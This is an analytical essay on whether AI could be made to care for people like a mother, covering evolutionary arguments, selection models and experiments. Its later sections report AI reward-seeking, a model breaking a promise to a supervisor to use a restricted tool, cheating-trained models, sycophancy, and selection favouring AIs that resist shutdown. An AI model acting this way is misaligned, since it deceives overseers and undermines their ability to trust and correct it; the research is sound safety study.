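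## Why critics call parental care a special case

Hinton's example is attractive because a mother cares for her baby even though she is far more capable than it is. Critics answer that her care comes from natural selection, not from her greater ability. Selection favoured mothers who cared for their babies because the babies carried their genes, and AI systems have no such genetic tie to people.

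Lions come close to a test of this explanation. A lioness feeds and defends her cubs for up to two years, but when new males take over the pride, they often kill the small cubs. The males belong to the same species as the mother and have at least as great a strength advantage over the cubs, which look and sound the same to all of them. The difference is that the cubs carry the mother's genes but not the males'.

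Stronger species seldom treat weaker ones gently. Herons eat frogs, and builders pour concrete over ants' nests without checking for them. When one wild species does look after another, it usually gets something in return. Ants guard aphids, for example, and drink the sugary liquid they give off. People look after pets and adopted children without such a return, but the feelings that lead them to do so evolved for their own offspring. So a critic can say that Hinton has picked the one relationship in which selection specifically favored strong creatures being gentle with weak ones.

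The critics are right that selection favoured maternal care because mothers share genes with their babies. But a mother doesn't need to detect those genes, because her hormones and the baby's crying prompt her to care for it. Biologists call the shared genes the ultimate cause of her care, and the hormones and crying its proximate causes. An AI might need neither genes nor hormones if something else made its training favour care. Developers would have to provide that, perhaps with help from customers who prefer considerate AI. How hard this would be depends on several other differences between an AI and a mother.

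### How an AI's position differs from a mother's

Without shared descent, there is no reason to expect care to appear by itself. Balogh's theorem supports the same point about training. If a learner's objective ignores other people, what hurts them has no effect on what it learns. The closest thing AI systems have to kinship is with one another. Balogh describes experiments in which Cloud and colleagues trained one model on another's output. The student model picked up the teacher model's behavioural traits even when the output was only sequences of numbers, but only if both came from the same base model or already behaved alike. A caring AI might pass on its care to closely related models in this way, but a misaligned one could also pass on its faults, and other experiments have shown misalignment spreading like this.

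A baby's dependence on its mother ends, but people might depend on a superintelligence permanently, so its care would have to be more reliable. Suppose a caregiver has a one in a thousand chance each year of permanently losing its concern. The chance that the concern lasts through a 20-year childhood is 0.999²⁰, or 98 per cent, but the chance that it lasts 1,000 years is 37 per cent. Human mothers provide no evidence about the longer period. Permanent dependence would also remove the safeguards a child gains by growing up, such as being able to argue with its mother, tell other people what she did or move out.

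Parental care also leaves the decisions to the parent. A crying baby can summon its mother, but she judges what the crying means and what to do about it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied to Hinton that developers should hard-wire "submission to humans" and "empathy" into AI, along with basic rules such as not running people over, according to illuminem. A mother has empathy for her toddler but does not submit to it, so she puts the kitchen knife out of reach even if the toddler screams for it. An AI modelled on her would overrule people when it thought they were wrong, so anyone who wants people to make the final decisions needs a different model.

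Mothers also live among adults as capable as they are, so relatives, doctors and courts can step in when a mother harms her child. Hinton's idea that AI mothers could control one that went rogue would provide a similar check, provided the others did not share its fault. People do have one advantage over a baby, because they build the AI and can test and retrain it while it is still less capable than they are.

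The gap in ability affects the quality of care more than whether care exists. A mother was once a baby and feels hunger and cold much as her baby does, so she can often guess its needs from her own. An AI would have to work out what is good for a creature quite unlike itself. House cats, which have benefited greatly from human affection, give some idea of care across a wider gap. One reader, who suspected that Hinton was wrong but was playing devil's advocate, called them the closest example we have of a weaker creature aligning a far more intelligent one. But many owners who are fond of their cats have them neutered and never let them outdoors. The owners are probably right that the cats live longer this way, but the cats did not agree to it and cannot understand the reasons. People, unlike cats, could tell an AI that it had misunderstood them.

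Finally, natural selection favored mothers whose young survived and bred, whereas developers reward models largely for giving answers people approve of and for completing tasks. Rewarding approval could teach a model to please people at the expense of their welfare, much as a parent rewarded for every smile and penalized for every tantrum would soon give out sweets at bedtime.

Christian (2025) asks how closely the concepts of alignment research resemble what other fields would recognise as care. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, summarises the answer. AI researchers first wrote a system's behaviour by hand, then designed rewards, then had systems learn from human demonstrations, and later from people's judgements about what they prefer. Christian thinks this has brought AI closer to caregiving, but points out that a carer often goes against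 what someone wants now for the sake of what is good for them. A system that developers score on immediate preferences would get a lower score for doing that. This is the easiest of the differences to change, because developers choose what to score in training but can't give an AI human ancestors.

### Would an AI honour its parents?

Some people reverse the comparison and hope that AI will treat humans well because humans made it. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this hope in *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that almost all mammals and birds care for their young, but that the young care for their parents in only a few species, including humans. Caring for parents is not universal even among primates.

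Relatedness cannot explain this imbalance, because mother and daughter are equally related to each other. The difference lies in the benefit. Suppose that feeding an ageing mother through a hard season means a daughter raises 0.2 fewer children on average. If the mother will have only 0.1 more children as a result, the benefit weighted by relatedness is ½ × 0.1 = 0.05. This is less than the daughter's loss, so selection favours daughters who keep the food. But if the mother can dig roots and mind her grandchildren well enough for the daughter to raise an extra 0.5 of a child, the gain exceeds the loss and selection favours feeding her.

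Yudkowsky and Soares think something like this happened in early human families. Large brains that needed a lot of energy meant a long childhood, so parents devoted a lot of time and resources to each child. People lived in groups, which helped them fend off predators, share meat and learn to use tools by copying one another. Children became useful well before they were fully grown, and old people could look after the young and pass on what they knew. People who cared for their parents therefore had a genetic advantage, and cultures that encouraged such care also had an advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any of these conditions will hold for AI. Even if all of them did, they say, some other factor could matter, such as the unpredictable ways AIs reflect on themselves.

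Critics give no count of species, but the pattern they describe, in which offspring seldom care for their parents, is what Hamilton's rule predicts. In many birds, grown offspring do help at a parent's nest, but mostly by raising younger siblings. Humans also have outside reasons to care for their parents. Parents can leave an inheritance, neighbours notice neglect, and since 2013 Chinese law has required grown children to visit their elderly parents often or keep in touch. A superintelligence would not need an inheritance and would have little reason to fear other people's disapproval.

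Yudkowsky and Soares argue that filial feeling in an AI would probably be bad for people. They expect the AI to care about something that only correlates with filial duty, even if it understands exactly what people mean by the term, just as people came to like sweetness rather than calories. It might keep people alive against their will. Or it might stop them having children, make the last generation fairly comfortable and take the rest of the universe for itself. The argument assumes that an approximation of the intended value would be harmful, but some approximations are not. A mother's love only approximates what natural selection favours, and children do well out of it. The examples suggest that the most important part of care is giving weight to people's objections, since an AI that gave them enough weight would do none of these things.

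*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) concentrates on how the human parents should behave. It calls for "autonomy-supporting parenting" of the most advanced AI systems, starting now, so that they develop self-confident personalities and internalize values. It also says people should cooperate more, to give AI more examples of cooperation to learn from, and should talk to language models as one subject to another. It suggests people could remain interesting to AI through their creativity, empathy and culture.

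Good parenting works on children who are already disposed to become attached to their caregivers and copy them. An AI has these dispositions only if it acquires them in training. Being interesting also provides little protection. Researchers kept chimpanzees in laboratories for decades because they found them so interesting.

### Care without a body

The philosopher Paul Thagard doubts that computers could have anything like a maternal instinct. *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026) reports his argument that such instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Machines can at best simulate caring, and a simulation does not guarantee how they will behave when incentives change.

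Other sceptics, including Boran and Harrison Dupré in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, question whether people have a maternal instinct at all. Sarah Blaffer Hrdy was more careful, telling National Geographic (2018) that all female mammals have maternal responses but that a mother who has just given birth isn't automatically ready to nurture. Hrdy's oxytocin and her husband's both rose when they became grandparents. Discover's *Is Maternal Instinct Backed by Science?* reports that foster mothers' oxytocin rose in response to the infants in their care much as biological mothers' did. It also describes a study in which fathers who had spent more time with their babies had closer connections between brain areas for emotion and for thinking.

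So care does not require pregnancy or shared genes. This doesn't refute Thagard, because foster mothers and grandfathers still have mammalian brains and hormones. He would expect oxytocin to rise in foster mothers too, as it did.

A better reply starts with the biology. In rats, the hormones of late pregnancy only speed up the onset of care, which daily contact with pups can also bring about. *Hormones and Behavior* explains that this contact seems to reduce the rats' fear of pups. Emotion Researcher's *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love* adds that damage to certain core brain regions makes both rats and sheep lose interest in their young, although the two species care for them differently. Rats carry their pups back to the nest, for example, and ewes don't carry lambs. Mammals therefore have a motive to care that is separate from any particular caring act. An AI would need something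 that did the same job, and nobody has shown either that a computer can do it or that only living tissue can.

In a 2021 book, Thagard gave the leading AI models low ratings on abilities including language, emotions and consciousness, and concluded that filling the gaps would probably take centuries. "I have never been so wrong so fast," Thagard (2026) writes in *AI Boom or Doom?*, a draft of a later book. In the draft, he treats it as increasingly possible that machines without human needs could be moral agents.

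Such a machine might work out what it ought to do for people and feel nothing for them. It is harder to say whether it would then act on that conclusion, and Thagard's doubt about simulated care is strong here. Visitors can't easily distinguish a parent who loves a child from one who is affectionate only in front of visitors. Normal biology doesn't guarantee care either, since parents with normal hormones have abandoned babies. With an AI, as with a parent, what matters is how it behaves when caring requires sacrifice and nobody is watching.

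### The danger of too much care

Some critics would object even if developers built an AI that cared about people as devotedly as any mother. Boran thinks the metaphor treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural in women, and wants governance and accountability instead of AI mothers. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a longtime friend of Hinton's, publicly disagreed with him and called for AI that preserves "human dignity" and "human agency".

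A devoted AI could take away people's agency by forbidding things or by doing everything for them. Stuart Russell worries about AI doing everything for people and calls the result "human enfeeblement". As machines take over more work, people would gradually lose the knowledge needed to run their own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Christian compares it to spoiling a child. Thagard's draft lists competence, relatedness to other people and autonomy as major human needs, and an AI could keep everyone fed and safe without meeting any of them.

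Rousse thinks people would lose the capacity to care about anything, which is more basic than knowledge. On this view, caring is a set of skills that people keep only by practising them. One is noticing that something matters before anyone has recommended it. Another is putting a vague unease into words, as when the phrase "sexual harassment" helped women to recognise and organise against mistreatment that was already common. Others are committing to things without knowing how they will turn out, making promises, and repairing the damage after breaking them. An AI that drafts every message, picks the best option and arranges every meeting removes the occasions for practice. Rousse therefore wants designers to move from "catering" to "caring".

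Rousse's account of how help can do harm is plausible, but it is a philosophical argument and includes no measurements of people who rely on AI. Unnecessary help is also hard to specify, as Balogh's small world shows. Failing to bring someone water counts as a harm there, so the child network learns a duty to help as well as a ban on poisoning, but it isn't penalized for helping too much. It would get a perfect score by bringing water every time, even to a thirsty person who could have fetched a glass without help and would have been better off doing so. Somebody would have to define unnecessary help before a network could learn to avoid it, and parents often disagree about what counts. Gopnik is right that good caregivers judge when to let go, but they do it case by case.

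An overprotective AI would still be far better than one that killed everybody. One commenter thought Hinton had stopped a step too early, but said humanity's prospects would look a lot better if people knew how to carry out his idea. Such care might be hard to undo, though. Overprotected teenagers usually leave home eventually and learn to cook, but people who had forgotten how to run their power stations and hospitals would have no way to leave the AI's care.

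### Training for care directly

Selection could favour care only where it led to more descendants, who shared the carer's genes. Developers have other reasons to produce care, and they can reward whatever they choose. If the present training target leaves care out, they can add it, for example by scoring human wellbeing as well as success at tasks. This is the most direct reply to the objection about genes, and it is correct but incomplete.

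Developers still have to check that they got what they asked for. In Balogh's experiments, the mother network had to learn to judge actions before it could teach the child. When its training concentrated on what the child was currently doing, its visible error fell to 0.000001, but its error over every combination of situation and action was 13 to 27 per cent. Balogh removed the discrepancy by also training the mother on actions the child had not chosen. That is practical in a world where a few people sometimes want water and a computer can list everything that might happen, but developers of a general-purpose AI can't make such a list.

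Defenders of Hinton's idea can also point out that care in nature is triggered by cues rather than by genetic relatedness itself, so it can extend to others. According to a researcher whose laboratory Smithsonian Magazine visited, prairie voles may form lifelong bonds with their mates by reusing the brain circuits for maternal care. If a mechanism that evolved for pups can attach a vole to its mate, perhaps a different mechanism could attach an AI to people.

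Critics find the same fact less comforting. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* stresses that love and care are separate from genetic fitness and likely to diverge from it as people live less like their ancestors. Birds that feed young cuckoos show that the defenders and the critics are both right. Most cues from humans would reach an AI as text, sound or images. Machines can produce all of these, so an AI that cared for anything that sounded grateful might end up looking after chatbots.

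Human writing also gives developers an advantage that natural selection lacked. A language model has already learned from novels, diaries and parenting manuals, and can explain why a parent should let a child risk falling off a bicycle. Training then has to connect this knowledge to the model's goals, which should be easier than creating the knowledge and the goals together.

It may still not be easy. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect human preferences to "rub off" on an AI from its data, except in some strange and indirect form. Balogh distinguishes the sources that teach people how to be good to others from the need that makes them look for such teaching. Readers of Seneca's letters or *To Kill a Mockingbird* can learn what hurts other people, but their need to know usually came from a parent who taught them when they were small that other people's troubles matter. A language model has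 more of these sources than any human reader, but having read them doesn't guarantee that it has the need.

### Whether rare means difficult

Selection keeps a trait that burdens an animal only if the trait leads to more descendants overall. The rarity of care between unrelated creatures therefore shows how seldom such care increases the carer's descendants, not how hard it is to produce. People find wheels quite easy to make, for example, yet no animal has them. Care for weak, unrelated creatures would be rare if it were very hard to produce, but selection would also make it rare if it were simple to produce and usually left the carer with fewer descendants, so its rarity is weak evidence of difficulty.

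Parental care has evolved repeatedly where it increases reproductive success. Amphibian lineages, for example, have readily gained and lost egg guarding. This suggests that simple forms of care are not hard to evolve, at least for animals that already have a brain to build them from.

The rarity of such care is evidence against the idea that intelligence alone makes animals kind to weaker ones. Chimpanzees, for example, are intelligent but hunt monkeys.

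Cases where people tried to instill care are better evidence of how difficult it is. Shepherds have used dogs to guard sheep since ancient times, although dogs descend from wolves, which eat sheep. A shepherd puts a puppy of a suitable breed among the lambs when it is a few weeks old, and it usually grows up attached to the flock and will defend it against wolves. On Middle Island in Australia, Maremma sheepdogs have guarded a colony of little penguins from foxes since 2006. People produced this attachment to unrelated animals through breeding and upbringing.

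People can deliberately produce care for another species, as they do with dogs that guard sheep. Some young guard dogs still chase lambs or kill them in rough play, so the shepherd corrects or replaces these dogs and breeds from more reliable ones. This works because a dead lamb is easy to see and the shepherd has more power than the dog. An AI's developers are in the same position only while they can notice its mistakes and correct them.

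## Whether selection by developers and users could replace shared genes

Developers train many models and release a few. Customers adopt some of those, and developers build the next models on whatever did well, reusing its code, its training data and sometimes its weights. So selection acts between AI systems, as well as on the traits that spread within one training run. Critics call the mother a special case because she shares genes with her child, whereas an AI shares none with people. But care could still spread among AI systems if people kept and copied the ones that showed it.

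### Hendrycks's argument that competition favours selfishness

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks expects the opposite. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He argues that AI systems meet all three because companies adapt models to different jobs, base new models on old ones and imitate whatever sells.

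Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. Suppose a firm can easily switch off one AI but relies on another for so much of its daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance. The second will probably last longer, and it counts as selfish even if it has no wishes and nobody designed it to be hard to remove.

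Competition between owners drives much of the selection. For example, one company might tell its AI agents never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents can do everything the first's can, and can also profit from breaking the law. If they rarely get caught, rivals have to copy this approach or fall behind. Hendrycks concludes that it isn't enough for some developers to build altruistic AI, because others will build less altruistic systems that outcompete it.

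He doubts that the usual biological routes to altruism will help. Animals return favours, but people will have little to offer an AI that is better than they are at everything, and people themselves seldom cooperate with ravens. Kin selection would make AIs favour one another, since we are more closely related to cows than to any AI. (Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule the wrong way round here, with the ratio of cost to benefit having to exceed relatedness. The slip doesn't matter to his conclusion. With relatedness at zero, the correct rule rules out any costly help.)

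The weak step in the argument is the inference that an AI that spreads will harm people. A model that gives good medical advice also spreads, and Hendrycks lists being useful among the traits that would help an AI spread. The next trait on his list is merely appearing useful. Whether selection favors useful AIs or those that only appear useful depends on what developers and users can observe.

### Breeding and going feral

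The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs bred by people, such as cocker spaniels, meet them too. They argue that undirected natural selection tends to produce selfish animals, whereas the result of breeding depends on what the breeder wants.

Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication is who controls reproduction. People decide which cows have calves, so cows are domesticated, whereas most house cats choose their own mates and are only partly domesticated. By this test current AI is thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which models to train, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems went feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power, selection would favour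 those that resisted being switched off.

Hendrycks had anticipated part of this reply. He wrote that people who are nominally in control mostly pick whatever keeps them competitive, so calling their choices "artificial" selection changes little. Boudry and Friederich respond with the example of aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers and regulators insist on safety and an airline that neglects it can go out of business. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy.

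That example works well for harms that customers notice. A plane crash is public, and people know which airline was responsible. But someone whose chatbot has agreed with their worst ideas for a year may not notice the harm, and may even rate the chatbot highly.

Boudry and Friederich also warn that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe. An army that kept only its most lethal systems would be breeding them, just as a company would by keeping only its most polite ones.

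### What breeding did to dogs

For thousands of years people have killed, or at least not bred, dogs that attacked them, and most dogs are now friendly. The livestock guardians in the previous section show that breeding and upbringing can even make a descendant of wolves bond with sheep. But breeders who wanted fighting dogs were able to produce them too.

In his plain-language version of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry admits that domestication is incomplete. Dogs still bite, disobey and resist going to the vet. Cattle and pigs are far more docile than their wild ancestors, but they fight fiercely if a slaughterman doesn't stun them first. These are everyday observations, not a study, but they suggest that breeders can greatly reduce aggression without removing an animal's drive to stay alive. AI may be easier to domesticate in this respect, because developers don't start with a wild animal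 that already has a survival instinct. They would need to remove one only if training had produced it.

Breeding also gave dogs a trait that probably nobody set out to breed. In 2013 Bridget Waller and colleagues found that shelter dogs found new homes sooner if they raised their inner eyebrows more often, which makes their eyes look larger and sadder. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues reported in 2019 that dogs have a well-developed muscle for this movement and that wolves mostly don't. People seem to have favoured, without noticing, dogs that made them feel protective.

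This is a worrying precedent for selection by users, which rewards whatever appeals to them at the moment of choice. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that because people select AI for satisfying their desires, nothing pushes it towards domination, and it is more likely to become a sycophant that confirms people in unrealistic beliefs. A sycophant would be better than a tyrant, but it would still please people at the expense of their welfare.

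In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers two further objections to the comparison, which the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels raised in a 2026 paper. The first is that farmers selected animals for milk or fur colour, which made no difference to who was in charge, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, "closing the very gap that enables human control". The second is that many parties select AI. A company may favour docile models, but platforms may then favour the versions that hold people's attention or get past filters, and adversaries favour those best at attacking.

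Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. This is not very reassuring, since a chess program can only choose chess moves. His better reply is that AI systems, like dogs, have thousands of independent breeders, whose different preferences make it less likely that all the systems will turn out selfish in the same way. But he grants that AI bred to hold attention could do harm, much as cigarettes designed to be addictive did. Human control of breeding therefore makes domineering AI less likely, but it produces care only if enough of the people choosing want care and can recognise it.

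### Lo and Zhao's model

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT worked out how well people would have to recognise it. They treat a family of models as a lineage of many "instances", each a fixed amount of computing power. A generation is one cycle of training and release, lasting about three months to a year.

In each generation, an instance either provides a service to people or puts everything it earns into making more instances. Instances that help therefore multiply more slowly in a normal generation. Occasionally, though, something goes wrong for the whole lineage at once, such as a fault in the weights its instances share. Instances then need restoring, and people prefer to restore those that helped them. The model is only about which lineages grow, so it doesn't require any AI to foresee this or to care about anyone.

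| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f | Share of a lineage's instances that help people |
| p | Probability that a generation brings a shared failure |
| c | Share of its earnings that an instance gives up by helping |
| s | Probability that people restore or reward an instance that helped; for one that did not, the probability is 1 − s |
| r | 2s − 1, the difference between those two probabilities |
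| B | Reward people give in a normal generation, as a share of normal earnings |
| H | New instances that people's help adds, after a failure, for each instance they restore |
| A | New instances that each instance produces after a failure without people's help |

If H is above zero, exactly one value of f, written f*, makes a lineage grow fastest in the long run (Theorem 1).

- If s = ½, then f* = 0.
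- If s is above ½ and r × B ≥ c, then f* = 1.
- If s is above ½ and r × B < c, then

f* = p × [1 + (1 − s) × B] / (c − r × B) − (1 − p) × (1 − s) / r − (1 − p) × (A / H) / r,

with any result below 0 counting as 0 and any result above 1 counting as 1.

In the first case, people treat helpful and unhelpful systems alike, so helping only puts a system's lineage at a disadvantage. This holds even if helpful AI leaves people richer and better able to support AI in general, because rival lineages would benefit too.

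The second case looks like Hamilton's rule, with r in place of relatedness. Relatedness matters in biology because it makes the benefits of helping go disproportionately to copies of the helper's genes, and accurate targeting similarly makes people's rewards go disproportionately to helpful systems. If people are right 90 per cent of the time, r is 0.8, so a lineage that gives up 10 per cent of its earnings to help needs a reward of at least 12.5 per cent (0.10 / 0.8).

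The resemblance is limited because Hamilton's B is the good done to the relative, while Lo and Zhao's B is what people give back. The theorem doesn't include the good done to people, so a service that saves a million lives benefits a lineage no more than one that saves ten if people reward both equally. This matters for the comparison with mothers because the relationship is closer to returning a favour than to kinship.

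### A case with numbers

In the third case, surprisingly, helping can be advantageous overall even though it becomes less common in every normal generation. The formula's first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second term subtracts the restoration that unhelpful instances get by mistake, and the third subtracts what a lineage can do for itself.

In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, a shared failure happens every 20 generations on average (p = 0.05), helping reduces an instance's copies by 10 per cent (c = 0.10), targeting is perfect (s = 1), helping brings no rewards in normal times, and AI cannot restore itself. The last two terms are therefore zero, and f* = 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5. In a normal generation, each unhelpful instance turns into 2 and each helpful one into 1.8. After a failure, people bring back each helpful instance once and none of the others. Over 20 generations with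 one failure, a single starting instance would grow as follows.

| Share that helps | Growth in a normal generation | Growth in the failure | Size after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 2.00 | × 0 | 0 |
| One tenth | × 1.98 | × 0.1 | about 43,000 |
| Half | × 1.90 | × 0.5 | about 99,000 |
| All | × 1.80 | × 1 | about 71,000 |

The wholly selfish lineage leads until something goes wrong, then disappears, while the wholly helpful one puts more into protecting itself than it needs to. So even with perfect targeting, selection in this example leaves half of all AI activity indifferent to people.

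### When helping stops paying

Poor targeting removes the advantage first. In the same example, f* falls from 0.5 to about 0.38 if people are right 90 per cent of the time, to about 0.18 at 80 per cent, and to zero below roughly 74 per cent. If failures come only once in 50 generations, that threshold rises to about 86 per cent. Making AI infrastructure more reliable therefore also makes helpfulness less worthwhile, which is awkward for engineers.

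AI that can restore itself needs people's goodwill less. With perfect targeting and a failure every 20 generations, f* reaches zero once a lineage's own capacity for recovery is about 53 per cent of what people offer. With a failure every 50 generations, 20 per cent is enough. A lineage that has to spend earnings on this capacity abruptly stops helping people once a unit spent on self-repair protects it more than a unit spent on helping. Lineages can also stop helping without any new technology. If people can restore only a limited number of instances, each instance in a growing AI population gets less help from them, and eventually too little to be worth earning.

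People may also stop checking which systems are helpful, because checking takes effort. If everyone shares the benefits of helpful AI equally, those who check do worse than those who don't, and Lo and Zhao show that the checkers then die out. Checkers who keep some extra benefit for themselves can survive, but only if there are enough of them at the start. In the example above, nearly half the population would have to check, without ever making a mistake, before a system did better by helping people than by not helping them.

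Punishing unhelpful AI works only if the penalty is neither too weak nor too harsh. Lo and Zhao give an example in which helping reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, a system can give up 15 per cent to look helpful instead, and inspectors get one case in ten wrong. Helpful systems then grow fastest only if the penalty takes away between about 12 and 56 per cent of an offender's growth. Unhelpful systems grow faster despite being punished if the penalty is weaker. With a harsher penalty, helpful systems lose so much from mistaken punishments that those that only look helpful outgrow them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar point about antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria unless they kill every bacterium.

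Selection may produce some helpfulness but not enough to sustain the human population. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose for illustration, and f* was high enough to sustain the population in only 2.4 per cent of them. Adding a reward of 20 per cent in normal times raised the figure to 36.4 per cent. They stress that these percentages are not real-world probabilities, because nobody knows the true ranges.

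### What the model takes for granted

The least certain number is p. Lo and Zhao know of no record of failures that would wipe out a whole family of models unless people restored it. Companies keep backups, and when a service goes down they restore it because it makes money, with little regard for whether it was good for its users. If restoration works this way in practice, s is close to ½ and the theorem's first case applies. Regulators or insurers could change this by making recovery or continued operation conditional on a system's record, but the system's helpfulness would then depend on their judgement.

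The mixture of helpful and selfish instances also depends on each instance choosing independently, but copies of one model tend to behave alike. When Lo and Zhao made all of a lineage's instances act together, selection favoured either complete helpfulness or none. In the example with a failure every 20 generations, their formula gives complete helpfulness instead of half. But this helpfulness disappears entirely once a lineage's own capacity for recovery passes about 16 per cent of what people offer. If instances choose independently, some helpfulness lasts up to about 53 per cent.

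Another problem is that the model mostly assumes lineages have already settled at f*. In simulations that started just after human control had ended, they typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations, to get close. AI will surely have changed radically by then. The model's assumption that people inherit a habit of checking or not checking AI is even stranger, because people can quickly change their minds or pay an agency to check for them. Free riding doesn't depend on inheritance, though. It already arises among consumers who want someone to audit chatbots but would rather not pay for it.

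### A population that evolves to pass its tests

Lo and Zhao represent all errors of judgement with a single number, s. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, examines these errors in more detail by simulating models that have to pass a test. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", each with one score for how good it looks on the test and another for how much good it does in the world. Beliefs that look good but do harm count as deceptive. Models with higher test scores are more likely to have offspring, which inherit their beliefs, sometimes with a few random replacements.

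Eicher built the simulation up in five levels and ran each setting about 50 times. In the simplest level, the outcome depended almost entirely on the correlation between the two scores. With no correlation, the share of beliefs that were deceptive rose from a quarter to about 35 per cent. With a perfect correlation, no beliefs were deceptive. Selecting more strongly for high test scores made little difference to how much good the models did. When random replacements added new beliefs, strong selection raised the final test score by 38 per cent compared with runs without replacements, while the good the models did declined slightly.

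The last level compared ways of improving the test. Making evaluators gradually better at seeing a belief's real effects reduced deception, but test scores fell too. Rewriting the questions to target common deceptive beliefs reduced the good that models did. Only a combination of better evaluators, changing questions and random replacements reduced deception and increased real value without lowering test scores. The paper's conclusion says that scores also improved, but its results show no significant change. Eicher did not try the measures in pairs, so it isn't clear that all three are necessary.

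The beliefs are pairs of random numbers, and Eicher did not fit their correlation to any real test. The simulation also assumes that a model's real effects influence its survival only through its test score. A model that harmed its users would have as many descendants as one that helped them, provided both passed. Lo and Zhao assume instead that people respond, though imperfectly, to what a system actually did for them. Choosing between these assumptions would require data that neither paper has on how often companies withdraw a model because it harmed people, and how often because a rival was cheaper or scored better.

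## Whether trained AI systems show the gap that the warning predicts

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, training should give AI systems proxy goals that match the training target in developers' tests but differ from it elsewhere. Retraining should remove the misbehaviour people notice but leave the goal that produced it. The views of critics such as Pope and MacAskill instead imply that trained systems should have goals close to the training target and make mistakes that developers can see and fix.

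Good behaviour in familiar situations favours neither side, and misbehaviour alone settles little, because the critics never said that AI would make no mistakes. The useful experiments change a model's circumstances, or correct a fault and check whether it appears elsewhere. In an early experiment of this kind, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

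### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In reinforcement learning, a language model's reward often comes from a grader, an automated process that scores its outputs. A model that follows its developers' intentions and one that pursues a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour follows its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

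They began with a harmless question of coding style. Python programmers can build a list with a for-loop or with a more compact expression called a list comprehension. The researchers produced fake papers, news articles and textbooks according to which the grader rewards comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership wants for-loops. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. Their measure is

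grader gap = (how often the first copy uses comprehensions) − (how often the second copy does).

In a hypothetical example, if the first copy used comprehensions 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap. If a model used comprehensions more only because it had just read a lot about them, both copies would do so equally and the gap would be zero.

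Models tend to suspect a trap when the prompt states the grader's preference, although this would be much easier than using fake documents. When the researchers tried it with GPT-5.5, the model treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user's way. The fake documents worked better. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to flatter. A version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tests had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that cheating was less ingrained in that model.

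The main experiment used checkpoints, or copies saved during training, of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The checkpoints came from a run that trained only for capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities changed less.

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then couldn't finish its task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives the rates at which the model broke its promise.

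| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty had come to depend on what the grader rewarded. It was not simply more dishonest, since it kept its promise more often than the early checkpoint when the fake documents described a grader that rewarded honesty. Without any fake documents, it broke the promise about as often as in the 87 per cent case. The documents probably drew the model's attention to honesty whichever preferences they described, so the difference within each row is more informative than any single figure.

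This result only partly fits each prediction. A reward-seeking model pursues something very close to its training target, so it resembles a person who wants as many descendants as possible, which few people do. On this point the critics' prediction was more accurate than the one drawn from human evolution. But the model pursued the score at the expense of what its developers wanted, and its behaviour changed sharply when its beliefs did, which is the kind of failure the warning is about. In the terms of Hubinger and colleagues, it looks more like a failure of outer alignment than of inner alignment.

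Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* cautions against treating reward on the current task as the only motive of this sort, since others close to the training target are at least as plausible. Højmark and colleagues' measure also doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it to protect some other goal, and the two could behave very differently when nobody is grading them.

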